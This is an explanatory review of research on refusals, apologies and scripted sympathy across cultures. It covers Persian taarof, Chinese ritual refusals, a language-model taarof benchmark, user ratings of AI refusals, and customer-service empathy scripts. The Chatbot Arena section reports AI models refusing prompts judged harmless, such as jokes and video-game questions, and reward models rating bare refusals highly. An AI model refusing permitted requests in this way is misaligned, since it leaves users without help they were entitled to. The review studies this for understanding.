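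The same study found differences between American men and women. A plain "no" made up 9.0% of the men's refusal components and 4.6% of the women's, and the women expressed thanks more than twice as often. These figures are uncertain because they come from five men and five women, but studies that compare nations often use groups hardly any bigger. Everyone in Ebsworth and Kodama's role plays was a woman, so any difference there between "Americans" and "Japanese" is strictly between some American and some Japanese women.

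People who share a language can also refuse differently. In *Sociopragmatic variation*, Félix-Brasdefer recorded 18 Mexican and 18 Dominican students, all men, in 108 face-to-face refusals to someone of equal status. The Mexicans used significantly more components and mostly refused indirectly, with softening, while the Dominicans tended to refuse directly, without softening, and in fewer and shorter turns. A single style of refusal in Spanish would therefore depart from the habits of at least one of these groups.

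The language someone writes in also doesn't show which refusal conventions they follow. The Japanese learners in Takahashi and Beebe's study carried Japanese patterns into English, and all four groups opened the pay-rise refusal with empathy. Fluency didn't necessarily remove the pattern. A learner who had lived in the United States and spoke English well refused the boss's party invitation with "I am very delighted and honored to be asked", which is grammatical but more formal than anything the Americans wrote. Takahashi and Beebe suggest that learners need good English before they can express a Japanese courtesy in it. They concede that their evidence for this is weak, but their data support the basic point about transfer well. An assistant that sees only a message in fluent English can't tell which refusal conventions the writer grew up with.

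### Refusals that nobody takes literally

In a ritual refusal, custom requires even someone who wants to accept to say "no" at first, and both sides expect another offer. Sadler and Eröz describe a guest in the United States who declines a second piece of cake twice, as is customary in the guest's home country, and waits for a third offer. The American host stops after two offers, so the guest doesn't get the cake.

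In Chinese, an invitation to stay for dinner may be real, or it may be a friendly way of saying goodbye. According to CARLA, the guest and host work out which it is in a few steps:

1. The host says, "Please stay for dinner."
2. The guest declines, giving the host's trouble or expense as the reason.
3. If the invitation was only a courtesy, the host gives way and suggests another time. If it was sincere, the host denies that it is any trouble and plays the meal down as something simple.
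4. The guest refuses again, and a sincere host insists more strongly. After about three rounds, the guest accepts, in words that keep the cost to the host small.

A guest can find out what the host wants by refusing, without either of them having to ask, because a sincere invitation grows stronger with each refusal and a courtesy invitation weakens. Both people also gain face, the host by being generous and the guest by being considerate.

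The Persian version is *taarof*, a system of ritual politeness that covers offers, payments, compliments, requests and who goes through a door first. *Unmasking the Factual-Conceptual Gap in Persian Language Models* (2026) describes a three-round ritual familiar to people who grew up in Iran. At the end of a taxi ride, the driver may say, "Be my guest this time." The passenger should insist on paying, and the driver may decline again before accepting the money when the passenger keeps insisting. A tourist who says thank you and gets out has mistaken a polite gesture for a real offer of a free ride. Close friends use less taarof with one another, and many sellers in big cities shorten the exchange.

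Most of these rituals concern offers and invitations, where refusing saves the other person trouble, so they don't directly describe how people refuse requests for help. But Zhang (2024), in *Ostensible Refusals in Mandarin Chinese*, finds that Mandarin speakers also use refusals they don't mean in reply to requests and suggestions, although linguists have rarely studied these. When an assistant offers to draft a letter and a user replies "no, don't trouble yourself", the user could be declining or could be waiting for a second offer. A user with the same habits might not take the assistant's first refusal as final either.

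### Can language models follow taarof?

*We Politely Insist* (Sadr, Heidariasl and colleagues, 2025) presents a test of 450 short role plays set in Iran. Custom calls for taarof in about 70% of them, and it would be out of place in the rest. In one, the model plays an employee whose boss is going to get coffee and asks if the employee would like some. The employee should decline at first. In another, the model plays a chief executive, and an employee brings a traditional tea to share, which could seem disrespectful to refuse.

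Five native Persian speakers checked the scenarios and the expected answers. GPT-4 judged whether each reply met the expectation, and agreed with human judgements in 94% of a sample of 50. The researchers tested five models and gave 30 of the scenarios to 33 people. The table shows the percentage of replies that met the expectation when the scenarios were in English.

| Who replied | Taarof expected | Taarof out of place |
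|---|---|---|
| Native Persian speakers | 81.8 | 90.9 |
| Heritage speakers | 60.0 | 87.3 |
| Non-Iranians | 42.3 | 81.8 |
| Five models (range) | 34–42 | 76–93 |

The models did about as well as people who weren't from Iran. They accepted offers straight away, treated compliments as deserved and asked for things directly. All five models date from 2024, so the scores are a poor guide to current assistants. When the answer key called for taarof, native speakers departed from it almost a fifth of the time, which suggests there is some room for disagreement about what custom requires.

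Translating the scenarios into Persian raised GPT-4o's score by 33 percentage points and DeepSeek V3's from 36.6% to 68.6%. Removing the words "in Iran" from the English version barely changed the larger models' scores. Those models had evidently learned more about taarof than their English answers reflected, and prompting them in Persian brought it out better than naming the country did. An Iranian who writes in English therefore benefits less from that knowledge than one who writes in Persian.

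Sadr and colleagues also ran an ordinary politeness classifier on the replies of one model, Llama 3. The classifier rated 84.5% of the replies polite or somewhat polite, but only 41.7% met Persian expectations. For example, "That's very kind, thank you so much!" is polite by almost any general standard but is the wrong reply to the taxi driver. A developer who checks refusals with a general politeness score could miss similar mistakes.

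The researchers trained Llama 3 on only 532 examples, using a method that learns from pairs of better and worse replies. On new scenarios that called for taarof, its correct replies rose from 29 to 62 out of 78, close to the native speakers' rate. Its score on scenarios that didn't call for taarof also rose slightly, from 17 to 19 out of 27, so it had not started using taarof everywhere. Without training, including twelve worked examples in the prompt raised Llama 3's score on the taarof scenarios from 37% to 58%.

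Some correct replies relied on gender stereotypes. GPT-4o insisted on paying for dinner because it was "customary in our culture for the man to cover the meal", although the scenario didn't specify the gender of the character it was playing and the custom applies to everyone. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku both scored significantly higher when the other person was a woman, partly because of such stereotypes.

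The benchmark tests role play with one reply per scenario, whereas taarof unfolds over several rounds. The models played Iranian employees, guests and friends, never an AI system refusing a user. *Progressing beyond Art Masterpieces or Touristic Clichés* (2026) adds that a test of one type of social interaction covers very little of a culture. That objection is fair when the benchmark is used to measure cultural knowledge in general, but weaker when it is used as evidence about politeness.

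One non-Iranian participant, who didn't know the ritual, was replying as a character who had already declined chocolate a couple of times. When the host said, "I won't take no for an answer," the participant wrote, "Excuse me? I said no!" The expected reply was to accept out of respect.

### Choosing a strategy or knowing one's place

According to Brown and Levinson's theory, a host who makes a guest an offer is imposing on the guest's negative face and should soften the offer. Several Asian linguists have argued that the theory is wrong about such cases because it treats a Western idea of politeness as universal.

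The Chinese linguist Yueguo Gu argued in 1990 that a Chinese host who presses an invitation doesn't normally threaten the guest's freedom, because insisting is polite and shows that the invitation is sincere. Gu saw politeness as a social norm with moral force, and people who break it can expect disapproval, whatever their strategy was.

In the late 1980s, Yoshiko Matsumoto and Sachiko Ide made a related argument about Japanese. Matsumoto pointed out that a Japanese speaker can't even say "today is Saturday" without choosing among a plain, a polite and a very formal word for "is". The sentence threatens nobody's face, but the wrong word can still offend because it has to fit the speaker's position relative to the listener. Ide used the term *wakimae*, usually translated as "discernment", for using the form that the relationship requires, much as an English speaker uses a plural verb after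 a plural subject. She contrasted this with "volition", the deliberate choice of a strategy, and argued that Brown and Levinson had described only volition.

Defenders of the universal theory can do more than repeat Usami's point that the R term already allows for culture. Atsushi Fukada and Noriko Asato gave them another answer in 2004 by applying the whole formula to honorifics. A remark about Saturday imposes nothing, but if the listener is the company president, distance and power are still large, so the total weight is too. The formula therefore predicts formal language even for harmless remarks. Universalists can also point out that Japanese speakers sometimes switch between plain and polite forms with the same person to sound closer or more distant, which looks a lot like strategy.

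The formula for face-threatening acts can be made to cover remarks about the day of the week, but then practically everything one says to a superior is a threat to face, and the term no longer sets refusals and criticisms apart. The objectors' position is also incomplete, because a rule about which verb form to use for the boss doesn't tell a speaker whether to give the boss an excuse, an alternative or an apology.

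Yasui's results suggest that each side is right about a different part of a refusal. The Japanese students softened their refusals with mostly the same components for the boss and the co-worker, but they added honorifics for the boss, so their relationship to the listener showed mainly in the grammar.

A Japanese or Korean refusal from an AI model can therefore include a suitable apology, reason and alternative but use verb forms that are too familiar or too grand. It can also use the right honorifics but give a reason that sounds like a lecture. Getting the forms right is harder for an assistant than for an employee, because an assistant has no settled rank. Among the small models that Wang and colleagues tested, Llama 3.1 was humble in Korean and Gemma 2 was familiar in German.

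## Does an apology or a sympathetic phrase make a refusal easier to accept?

Experiments in psychology and computer science have not shown that an apology makes a refusal easier to accept. Between people, adding an apology to a social rejection did not make it less hurtful and sometimes seemed to make it worse. When an AI model refuses, users' ratings depend mostly on how much help they still get. The effect of sympathetic wording is harder to isolate because most experiments change other parts of the reply at the same time.

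### Turning down someone who wants your company

Freedman, Burgoon and colleagues (2017), in *When Saying Sorry May Not Help*, studied social rejection, or turning down someone who asks for your company. They first had 1,096 people write a "good way of saying no" to an imaginary person called Taylor. Depending on the scenario, Taylor wanted to join a weekly lunch with colleagues, go on a date with the participant, become friends after a party, or stay on as the participant's roommate for another year. The researchers counted a reply as apologetic if it contained any form of "sorry" or "apology", and 39% did. Small teams of raters then imagined being Taylor and scored how hurt and how accepted each reply would make them feel.

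| What Taylor wanted | Replies with an apology | Average hurt with and without an apology (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| To join the lunch | 52% | 3.92 and 3.62 |
| A date | 29% | No significant difference |
| A friendship | 35% | 4.65 and 4.37 (not quite significant) |
| To stay roommates | 22% | 4.82 and 4.51 |

Psychologists often express a gap like this as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores:

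d = (M₁ − M₂) / SD

For the four scenarios combined, d was 0.35, between the conventional values for a small effect (0.2) and a medium one (0.5). If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen reply with an apology would be more hurtful than one without about 60% of the time, compared with 50% if apologies made no difference.

This doesn't show that the apologies caused the hurt, because the writers chose whether to apologise, and the replies with apologies may also have differed in other ways. Only 14 raters judged the replies, five for the lunch scenario and three for each of the others.

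Freedman and colleagues dealt with this problem in their next experiments by assigning the apology at random. A psychology student chatted for a minute with another student, who was secretly working for the researchers. The experimenter then asked this helper whether the two of them should do the next task together. The helper answered either "No. I don't want to work with you" or "No. I'm sorry. I don't want to work with you." Helpers had practised with recordings of their own voices to keep their tone the same in both versions.

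People don't like to admit that a stranger has hurt them. Students in both groups rated their hurt below 2 on a seven-point scale, with no significant difference between the groups. The researchers therefore also measured aggression by telling the students that the helper disliked spicy food and letting them decide how much hot sauce the helper would have to eat.

In the first experiment, with 135 students, those who heard an apology poured an average of 5.82 grams and the others 3.19 grams. The p-value, which is the chance of a gap at least this large if the apology made no difference, was 0.047, just under the usual cut-off of 0.05. In a repeat with 236 students, the averages were 9.06 and 5.81 grams, with a p-value of 0.08. Before analysing the repeat, the researchers removed three students who poured between 189 and 245 grams. Two had heard no apology, so keeping all three would have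 narrowed the gap.

Pooling the two experiments gives a significant but small effect (d = 0.27). The abstract reports 355 students in total, but the two samples add up to 371. The same researchers also ran the replication, using the same procedure at the same university. The result gives reason to doubt that apologies help, but it is weak evidence that they do harm.

In the last experiment, online participants watched a video in which Taylor asks a roommate, Jamie, to share again next year, but Jamie has already found another place. The researchers cut the words "I'm sorry" from half of the videos and analysed the answers of the 426 viewers who correctly remembered whether Jamie had apologised. Viewers who heard the apology thought Taylor would feel more compelled to express forgiveness than those who didn't (4.27 against 3.53 on average), but no more likely to feel it (3.42 against 3.40).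 The two groups gave almost the same estimates of Taylor's hurt (5.20 and 5.21).

Viewers were guessing how a character would feel, so the experiment shows only what effect people expect an apology to have. They also rated the apologetic rejection as less sincere, but that comparison is hard to interpret because the survey asked how sincere the apology was, and half of the viewers hadn't seen an apology.

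### Why might an apology backfire?

One explanation Freedman and colleagues offer is that people are expected to forgive someone who apologizes, so Taylor has to say "that's fine" while still feeling left out. Viewers in the video experiment did see an obligation to forgive, but the estimates of hurt didn't change, so the experiment doesn't support the idea that the obligation adds to the hurt. Pressure to forgive may still be ethically objectionable, even if it does no measurable harm.

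The researchers also point to earlier findings that apologies help after an accident, such as a spilled drink, but can backfire after a deliberate act. A rejection tends to look deliberate, because even someone who turns down one invitation to accept another for the same evening has chosen between them.

If that is right, "I'm sorry" should work better when an AI model can't open a broken link than when it won't write a fake sick note. A user refused the note may well think a company has decided against them. Freedman and colleagues leave the difference between intentional and unintentional rejections to later research.

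Their experiments also differ from an AI refusal in other ways. The helper who said "I don't want to work with you" gave no reason, and "I don't want to" makes the apology sound hollow, whereas an assistant usually says it can't. The students also learned that someone who had just met them didn't want their company, which is more personal than failing to get a document. They reacted within minutes, so the results don't show how anyone felt the next day. Most participants were students or other people recruited in and around a Texas university.

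The position of the kind words may also matter. Business writers once learned to open a rejection letter with something positive, known as a buffer. Freedman and colleagues cite research by Locker from 1999 in which buffers left rejected job applicants more upset, because the bad news then came as a surprise. Opening the reply about the sick note with "I understand how stressful this is" could have the same effect, since the user may then expect the note to follow. AI models now rarely build up to a refusal like this. Li and colleagues found an explanation before the refusal in only 3% of cases on average.

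A refusal without an apology can still be easier to take than no reply at all. In *When Silence is Not Golden*, Rudert, Hales and colleagues (2017) had participants apply for an apartment and then excluded them. Some heard nothing more, while others received a friendly, neutral or hostile message. Getting a message, even a hostile one, improved people's sense of belonging, self-esteem, control and mattering to others. It mainly helped them recover and did less to soften the initial blow. This is an argument against safety filters that block an exchange without telling the user, but not for sympathetic wording, since hostile messages also helped.

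### How users rate AI refusals

People ask an AI model for text or answers, so it can soften a refusal in a way that Jamie couldn't, by supplying part of what they wanted. Researchers tested this with 480 people in the United States, who each rated eight pairs of requests and replies. They imagined having either a harmless or a malicious motive for the request. The replies were a full answer, a partial answer, a bare refusal, a refusal with an explanation, or a refusal that redirected the user to something else.

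Bare refusals got the worst ratings, especially for helpfulness, satisfaction and willingness to use the model again. Partial compliance also scored lower than a full answer, but the drop was less than half as large as for a bare refusal. Explanations and redirections scored in between, with explanations slightly ahead, particularly on transparency.

The motive participants imagined made very little difference overall, except that those playing malicious users reacted more negatively to refusals than those playing harmless ones. However, the participants were acting, and the researchers couldn't check whether they stayed in role. Someone who really wants to hurt a colleague may react quite differently from someone paid to imagine it.

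Partial compliance probably did well because it gives users something they can use, such as the general layout of a sick note, even when the tone is cold. None of the five kinds of reply was defined by sympathy, so the experiment can't show whether a sympathetic phrase would have improved any of them.

The same researchers also tested six automatic judges, five of them reward models. The judges often ranked partial compliance lowest among the ways of refusing, and several gave bare refusals the top score when the user's motive was malicious. Training an assistant on such scores would push it away from partial compliance, the kind of refusal that people liked best. The nine language models in the study used partial compliance less than other kinds of refusal.

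*As an AI language model, I cannot* (2024), an earlier study from the time of GPT-4, compared four styles of denial: a brief one without a reason, a factual one, an opinionated one, and one that diverted the user to something else. Participants found the brief denial the most frustrating and the least useful and appropriate, and they generally liked the diverting one. This fits the later results, but the brief denial again lacked both a reason and warmth, so its poor ratings don't show which of the two people missed.

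Chatbot Arena provides evidence from outside the laboratory. Visitors to the website type a prompt, see replies from two models, and choose the better one or declare a tie. For *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, Pasch (2025) labelled 3,500 replies by hand, used them to train a program that recognises refusals, and applied it to nearly 50,000 of these comparisons. The program distinguishes ethical refusals, which concern safety, legality or decency, from technical ones, such as those given because the model has no access to current prices.

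| Type of reply | Contests won | Contests won against an ordinary answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 36% | – |
| Answer with an ethical caveat | 38% | 27% |
| Answer with a technical caveat | 30% | 25% |
| Technical refusal | 16% | 13% |
| Ethical refusal | 8% | 4% |

Because ties are common, even an ordinary answer wins only about a third of the time. An ethical refusal wins far less often than an ordinary answer, and half as often as a technical refusal. Pasch suggests that people accept a technical limit as a fact about the software but take an ethical refusal as a judgement of themselves.

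Ethical refusals are defined by why the model refused, not by how they sounded, so the visitors may have objected to the decision rather than to any moralising. One example of an ethical refusal is "I'm sorry, I cannot help with that request", which doesn't moralise. About 70% of the ethical refusals answered prompts that OpenAI's moderation tool considered harmless, including light-hearted jokes and questions about cheating in video games. The refusal won 11% of the time when the tool had flagged the prompt, compared with 7% when it hadn't. For hate speech the figure was 17%, though from only 41 cases.

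Wording made some difference. Ethical refusals that were one standard deviation longer had a win rate 9 percentage points higher, and those that matched the topic of the prompt more closely by the same measure had a win rate 1.6 points higher. Pasch therefore advises developers to avoid stock refusals and to include reasons or alternatives. The advice is sensible, but length is a crude measure of whether a refusal gives reasons, and people who compare chatbot replies tend to prefer longer ones anyway. Length also made no significant difference to the win rate of technical refusals.

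Pasch did not measure politeness or tone. The data would also be poorly suited to studying apologies, because "I'm sorry" was one of the phrases used to find replies for hand labelling, so the labelled sample probably contains more apologetic refusals than a random sample would.

### Changing only the sympathetic words

To measure the effect of sympathetic wording, an experiment has to vary that wording while keeping the reason, the help offered and preferably the length the same. The hot-sauce experiments come close to this for an apology between people, since the two rejections differed only in the words "I'm sorry". The closest experiments with AI models study mistakes, emotional support and medical advice rather than refusals, and in all these cases the model goes on to help.

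Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues (2025), in *Who's Sorry Now*, showed 162 online participants conversations in which a chatbot makes a mistake, apologises and puts it right. In one, it gets the time of a restaurant booking wrong. The correction was the same in every version, but the apology took three forms:

- The rote apology was just "I'm sorry."
- The explanatory apology added a cause, in this case that the chatbot had overlooked a time zone.
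- The empathic apology began "I'm so sorry" and acknowledged the confusion and inconvenience.

Participants saw the apologies in pairs and chose the one they preferred. The researchers used the Bradley–Terry model to turn these choices into a ranking. The explanatory apology came first overall, the empathic one second and the rote one last.

For the booking, people clearly preferred an explanation to an empathic apology, and an empathic apology to a bare "sorry". When the chatbot had suggested nursing or teaching to a woman who liked problem-solving, people preferred the empathic apology, and the explanation did no better than the bare "sorry". The explanation attributed the suggestion to biases in the training data, which some participants took as an excuse. When the chatbot had invented a citation, none of the differences was significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

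Of the participants who rejected an empathic apology, 14% said they did so because it contained unnecessary information, and only 2 to 3% called it patronising or complained of false emotion. Of those who chose a rote apology, 61% said they liked its brevity.

These results support giving a reason and suggest that sympathy can help when the chatbot has wronged someone. They are less informative about refusals. A wrong booking time is an accident, and apologies between people tend to work after accidents, whereas a refusal is usually deliberate. The chatbot also fixed its mistake every time, and the fictional user thanked it. Every version included "sorry", so the experiment compares sympathy with an explanation but does not test whether an apology is better than none. The rote version was also much shorter than the other two, which may partly explain its low ranking.

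In *How Would You Like Your AI to Respond?*, Huang, Xu and Hong (2026) gave 51 people replies to twelve situations, such as a promotion, insomnia or a death. The replies came in unemotional, moderately emotional and deeply emotional versions, which the researchers kept as similar as they could in length and amount of advice. Although participants knew that software had generated the emotion, their average satisfaction was 4.96 for the unemotional replies, 7.98 for the moderate ones and 7.96 for the deep ones. Opinions of the deep version varied much more. By the end, fourteen people preferred more emotion than they had at the start, and nine had switched their preference from deep to moderate, often because the deep replies seemed exaggerated or artificial.

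Sympathetic wording can please people even when they know a machine produced it. But someone who has just described a death came partly for sympathy, unlike a user who only asked for a sick note.

### Warmer but less authentic

A sympathetic phrase can also have two effects that cancel out. Seitz (2024), in *Artificial empathy in healthcare chatbots*, asked 355 people to imagine a chest pain and describe it to a medical chatbot. All the chatbots asked the same questions and gave the same assessment, in which a harmless muscle tension was the likeliest cause. They differed only in a few short phrases:

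| Chatbot | Example | Warmth | Authenticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No empathy | – | 4.22 | 5.45 |
| Empathetic | "I can well understand your concerns." | 4.91 | 4.42 |
| Sympathetic | "I am sorry to hear that." | 4.94 | 4.55 |
| Offering help | "I will give my best to help you." | 4.78 | 4.90 |

Every kind of empathy made the chatbot seem warmer but less authentic, meaning that it seemed more to be faking what it is or putting on an act to please the user. The offer of help reduced authenticity the least, though Seitz had expected no reduction.

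Seitz then estimated how each change affected people's intention to use the chatbot. Compared with the plain chatbot, the sympathetic one scored 0.71 higher on warmth and 0.90 lower on authenticity. Each extra point of warmth went with 0.36 more trust, and each extra point of authenticity with 0.28 more. Each point of trust went with a 0.87 stronger intention to use the chatbot. Multiplying along each path gives:

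Through warmth: 0.71 × 0.36 × 0.87 ≈ +0.22

Through authenticity: −0.90 × 0.28 × 0.87 ≈ −0.22

The gain and the loss are equal, and the four chatbots did not differ significantly in trust or intended use. The later steps of the calculation rely on correlations, because Seitz could assign people to a chatbot but not to a level of trust. The overall result doesn't depend on those steps. A developer who asked users only about warmth would conclude that the phrases worked, even though asking whether they would use the chatbot would show no benefit.

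Two other experiments also found that sympathetic phrases made health chatbots seem less authentic. In an earlier experiment with 403 people, Seitz found that emotional phrases made a chatbot seem more like a social presence but less authentic, while caring behaviour had the opposite effect. Kim, in the *Asia Marketing Journal*, reports that phrases expressing shared feeling made the chatbot seem less authentic, which lowered satisfaction and the wish to use it again. The size of these effects depended on whether the illness carried a stigma.

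The problem seems to come partly from the speaker being a machine. When Seitz repeated the experiment with a conversation between humans, the sympathetic phrases no longer reduced perceived authenticity. Viewers of the roommate video did find a human's apology insincere, but Jamie was refusing, while the person in Seitz's experiment was helping. Sympathy may seem more genuine from someone who is helping than from someone who could have said yes but refused. An AI model that says "I'm sorry to hear that" and then refuses would have both disadvantages, although none of these experiments tested that combination.

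An offer of help is safer only if the model can follow through on it. "I will give my best to help you" suited a chatbot that was about to assess chest pain. After a refusal to forge a sick note, the same words would be false unless the model then helped in another way, such as by drafting a message to the employer.

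## What has customer service found out about scripted sympathy?

Customers can usually tell when an employee is following a script, but they don't always mind. In American studies of hotels, they minded most when they had asked for something personal or when the employee seemed to be acting mechanically. Scripted sympathy in customer service resembles an AI model's sympathetic wording in that someone at a company chooses the phrases in advance and another speaker delivers them to many strangers. However, most of the research concerns customers who got what they wanted or whom the company had let down by mistake, and very little concerns refusals.

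### Why companies write the sympathy in advance

In *Styling the worker*, Cameron (2000) examined manuals, checklists and interviews from British call centres. Some centres used scripts that fixed every word the operator said, while others used prompt sheets that listed the steps of a call and left the wording open. Most centres also had rules about style, such as smiling while speaking. For calls about car accidents, one insurance centre suggested questions like "was anyone hurt?" and phrases like "that must have been very distressing for you".

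*Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* prescribes an "empathetic apology" for certain refusals but leaves the wording to the model, as a prompt sheet does for a customer service agent.

Companies script calls for several reasons. The reason given in one directory-enquiries manual was that callers should have an experience that is "consistent every time they call", although Cameron found no evidence that callers want identical wording. One centre told its operators that a new script would improve the service, and told supervisors in a memo that it hoped for shorter calls. Scripts also save on training. *The Effects of Service Scripts on Customer Satisfaction* (Kwortnik and Withiam, 2013) points out that a strong script lets even a new hire complete a routine task properly.

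Caution about liability is another likely reason. Hultgren (2009), in *Linguistic Regulation and Interactional Reality*, reproduces a Scottish insurer's manual that suggests "I'm sorry you've had that experience". This expresses regret without admitting that the company caused anything. An employee who improvises might say "I'm sorry, we got that wrong", which carries more legal risk because it admits fault.

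To check that staff followed the rules, the insurer also had an assessor score five or ten of each agent's calls every month, and the results affected bonuses and promotion (Hultgren, 2017, *New perspectives on language and gender*). Call-centre staff are therefore speaking both to the customer and to whoever assesses the call. Some of the workers Cameron interviewed said that in practice they put the supervisor ahead of the customer, because the supervisor's judgement had more immediate consequences. Training an AI with a reward model creates a similar situation, since users' reactions count only as far as the score captures them.

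A crude rule can also make agents behave oddly. The insurer told agents to use the customer's name at least twice per call but set no maximum. The Open University's *The language of call centres and why it can “offend the ears”* describes how agents under time pressure overuse such phrases as shortcuts to politeness. Saying a name is the quickest way to sound personal, and it doesn't require listening, so hurried agents choose it. In another article, the Open University quotes an agent who said the caller's name five times in a few minutes, including "What company is it you're calling from, Chris?"

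### Emotional labour

The sociologist Arlie Hochschild called this side of the job "emotional labour" in 1983, meaning managing one's own feelings and the customer's as part of paid work. An employee can do this by surface acting, which is showing a feeling they don't have, or by deep acting, which is trying to feel it. A hotel receptionist who greets a late guest with a smile but feels no sympathy is surface acting, while one who first imagines being stranded in a strange city at midnight, in order to feel sympathy, is deep acting.

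Employers often ask for the second. Cameron quotes a management book by David Freemantle that advises staff facing a cold customer to convince themselves that there is a "warm, caring, loving human being" underneath. The directory-enquiries manual told operators to sound as if they had been waiting all day for that particular call, although they were supposed to finish a standard call in 32 seconds or less.

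This work can be hard on the people who do it. Operators complained to Cameron that the role was artificial, and some complained that it was extremely subservient. At a union conference in 1998, women who worked for a Californian supermarket chain said that male customers mistook their compulsory friendliness for romantic interest. Kwortnik and Withiam warn hotel managers that an employee who spends all day surface acting will burn out.

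An AI model can produce a sympathetic sentence for almost nothing, so a company has no payroll reason to limit how many it uses. The low cost may also make the sentence mean less to the person who receives it. When an operator with a queue of callers spends an extra minute talking about someone's accident, that caller gets time the operator could have spent on somebody else. A model gives up nothing comparable when it adds "that must have been distressing" to its reply.

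### Do customers notice, and do they mind?

Victorino, Verma and Wardell tested scripts by showing people videos of hotel staff. One situation was a standardised service, checking in a guest, and the other was a customised service, the kind a concierge provides when a guest wants a restaurant recommendation. The researchers made a heavily scripted, a moderately scripted and a relaxed version of each, and received just under 500 responses.

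The amount of scripting made no significant difference to how people rated check-in, though the heavily scripted version scored slightly higher than the others. For the customised service, the heavily scripted version scored significantly lower than the other two, which did not differ from each other. A moderate script therefore did no measurable harm, even when the guest wanted individual attention.

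People noticed the scripts in both situations. *Can Customers Detect Script Usage in Service Encounters?*, a related video experiment, found that viewers could distinguish different degrees of scripting in both standardised and customised service. Wardell told Business Wire, in *New Research Shows Consumers Are Savvy to Scripted Service Encounters*, that guests who approach a concierge want to feel that "the person cares about their request", whereas at the front desk they mostly want the key.

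Many requests to an AI model are more like a question for the concierge. Someone who explains a difficult situation at work and asks for a sick note has made a personal request, and GPT-4o's stock reply, "I'm sorry, I can't assist with that request", doesn't address any of the details. Asking a model to open a type of file it can't read is more like a request at the front desk, and a standard reply will probably do. Current models usually vary their wording to suit the request, so their refusals are more like the moderate script. But the participants in the experiment watched videos of other people's encounters, in which no guest was refused anything, so it is uncertain how far the result applies to AI refusals.

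A later survey asked just over 2,400 American hospitality customers about their experiences. Kwortnik and Withiam report that these customers generally disliked scripts but were more favourable when the employee seemed sincere, even if the script was strict. They objected most to obvious surface acting. Most cared more about how staff treated them than about the task, though they considered completing the task essential, and at check-in and check-out the task mattered more. The survey can't show that sincerity caused the better opinions, because guests who enjoyed a stay may also remember the staff as sincere.

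In a 2005 experiment, Alicia Grandey and colleagues used videos of a hotel check-in in which the clerk's friendliness looked either authentic or faked. Authenticity made the clerk seem friendlier, but it increased satisfaction only when the clerk also did the job well. This suggests that warmth adds to good service but doesn't make up for bad service. A refused user may feel that the job hasn't been done at all, however sincere the regret sounds. Still, some users will recognize that an assistant that declines to forge a document may have acted correctly, unlike a clerk who handles a check-in badly.

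People in these studies could judge sincerity from a face and a voice. Someone reading a typed refusal can judge little more than whether the words fit the situation and whether they have appeared before. A phrase that a skilled receptionist could make convincing may therefore look like surface acting on a screen. That would fit Seitz's finding that sympathetic phrases made a chatbot seem less authentic but had no such effect in a conversation between humans.

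A debt collection call is more like a refusal than a hotel check-in is, because the agent often has to insist on something the other person doesn't want. Harrington, who studied such calls, suggests that call centres loosen their control over how agents speak, so agents can handle unpredictable and sometimes volatile conversations.

### One style in four countries

Companies have also exported these phrases. For her thesis, Hultgren compared the instructions that call centres in Scotland, Denmark, Hong Kong and the Philippines gave their staff. Each asked agents to express empathy and suggested much the same wording.

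| Call centre | Language of the calls | Suggested wording |
|---|---|---|
| Scotland, insurance | English | "I understand that must be really frustrating for you" |
| Denmark, mobile phones | Danish | "I understand your problem" (translated) |
| Hong Kong, finance | Mostly Cantonese | "We understand that this is difficult, but we are here to help you" |
| Philippines, for customers in the United States | English | "I understand your frustration", followed by a restatement of the problem |

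All four also told agents to listen "actively", which means letting the caller hear them listening, with sounds like "mm" and "OK". In Brown and Levinson's terms, the instructions emphasised positive politeness more than deference.

Hultgren traces the style to the United States, where the first call centre reportedly opened in the 1960s. The Hong Kong centre was a branch of an American company. The Danish company had hired an Australian-based consultancy. Its training material kept English headings such as "Problem Solving" and used a word-for-word translation of "active listening". So a call held entirely in Danish could follow a plan written for English speakers.

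### How far did the agents go along with it?

Hultgren had recordings of real calls from Scotland and Denmark, so she could check whether agents followed their instructions. The table gives the percentage of calls in which agents followed each rule, counting only calls where the rule applied.

| Rule | Scottish agents | Danish agents |
|---|---|---|
| Greet the caller in the set words | 52 | 0 |
| Acknowledge the caller's problem | 55 | 28 |
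| Ask or tell the caller before putting them on hold | 79 | 12 |
| Check understanding | 33 | 18 |
| Show active listening | 100 | 96 |
| Summarise | 97 | 100 |
| End on a personal note | 4 | 10 |

The differences in the first four rows are statistically significant and those in the last three are not. The Danish agents did better on a rule about asking questions, but the two companies had worded that rule differently and the Danish version was easier to follow.

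The second row is closest to an empathy script. One Scottish agent answered a caller's complaint with "I do apologize you had to phone TWICE for the same matter". At the same point in a call, a Danish agent said, in translation, "try to give me your mobile number". Hultgren interprets the Danish reply as considerate in its own way, because it starts solving the problem and doesn't waste the caller's time. She cites a comparison of tourist offices in which Danish conversations also got to the point faster than German ones.

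The Danish agents openly resisted some of the rules. An American consultant had urged them to thank customers for calling, but they refused because it didn't come naturally, and the phrase never occurs in the recordings.

Resistance to training is not always cultural. The Scottish company regulated speech more thoroughly and asked staff to come in on a Saturday for an "empathy course". The Danish company ran no such course and was in a different industry. The rule about putting callers on hold applied in only 14 Scottish and 25 Danish calls, and the Danish greetings came from just 18 agents, so a few people's habits could have affected the result considerably. The proportion of women is unlikely to explain the difference, because women followed the rules more than men in both centres and made up a larger share of the Danish workforce.

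Hultgren didn't measure how callers reacted either. Her results suggest that Danish agents found parts of the style unnatural. Danish customers may have felt the same, or they might have liked a little more sympathy than they got.

Even when agents want to sound warm, their languages may not give them the same choices. Scottish agents used the caller's first name in 52% of calls and a title, usually with the surname, in 35%. Danish agents used first names in 27% and titles in 2%, and mostly avoided names. Many found first names too familiar, but the formal alternative has almost died out in Denmark and can imply that the customer is old. A Danish agent who worries about sounding overfamiliar therefore has no option as safe as the Scottish agent's "Mrs Campbell".

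### American values or company values?

In a 2002 work that Hultgren quotes, Cameron argued that exporting a style of speaking also exports its values. People keep their own language but have to follow "someone else's definition of what is acceptable or desirable" in it. The call-centre style assumes, for example, that a stranger should take a personal interest in you and that saying so is friendly. Someone who considers feelings private may find the same words intrusive.

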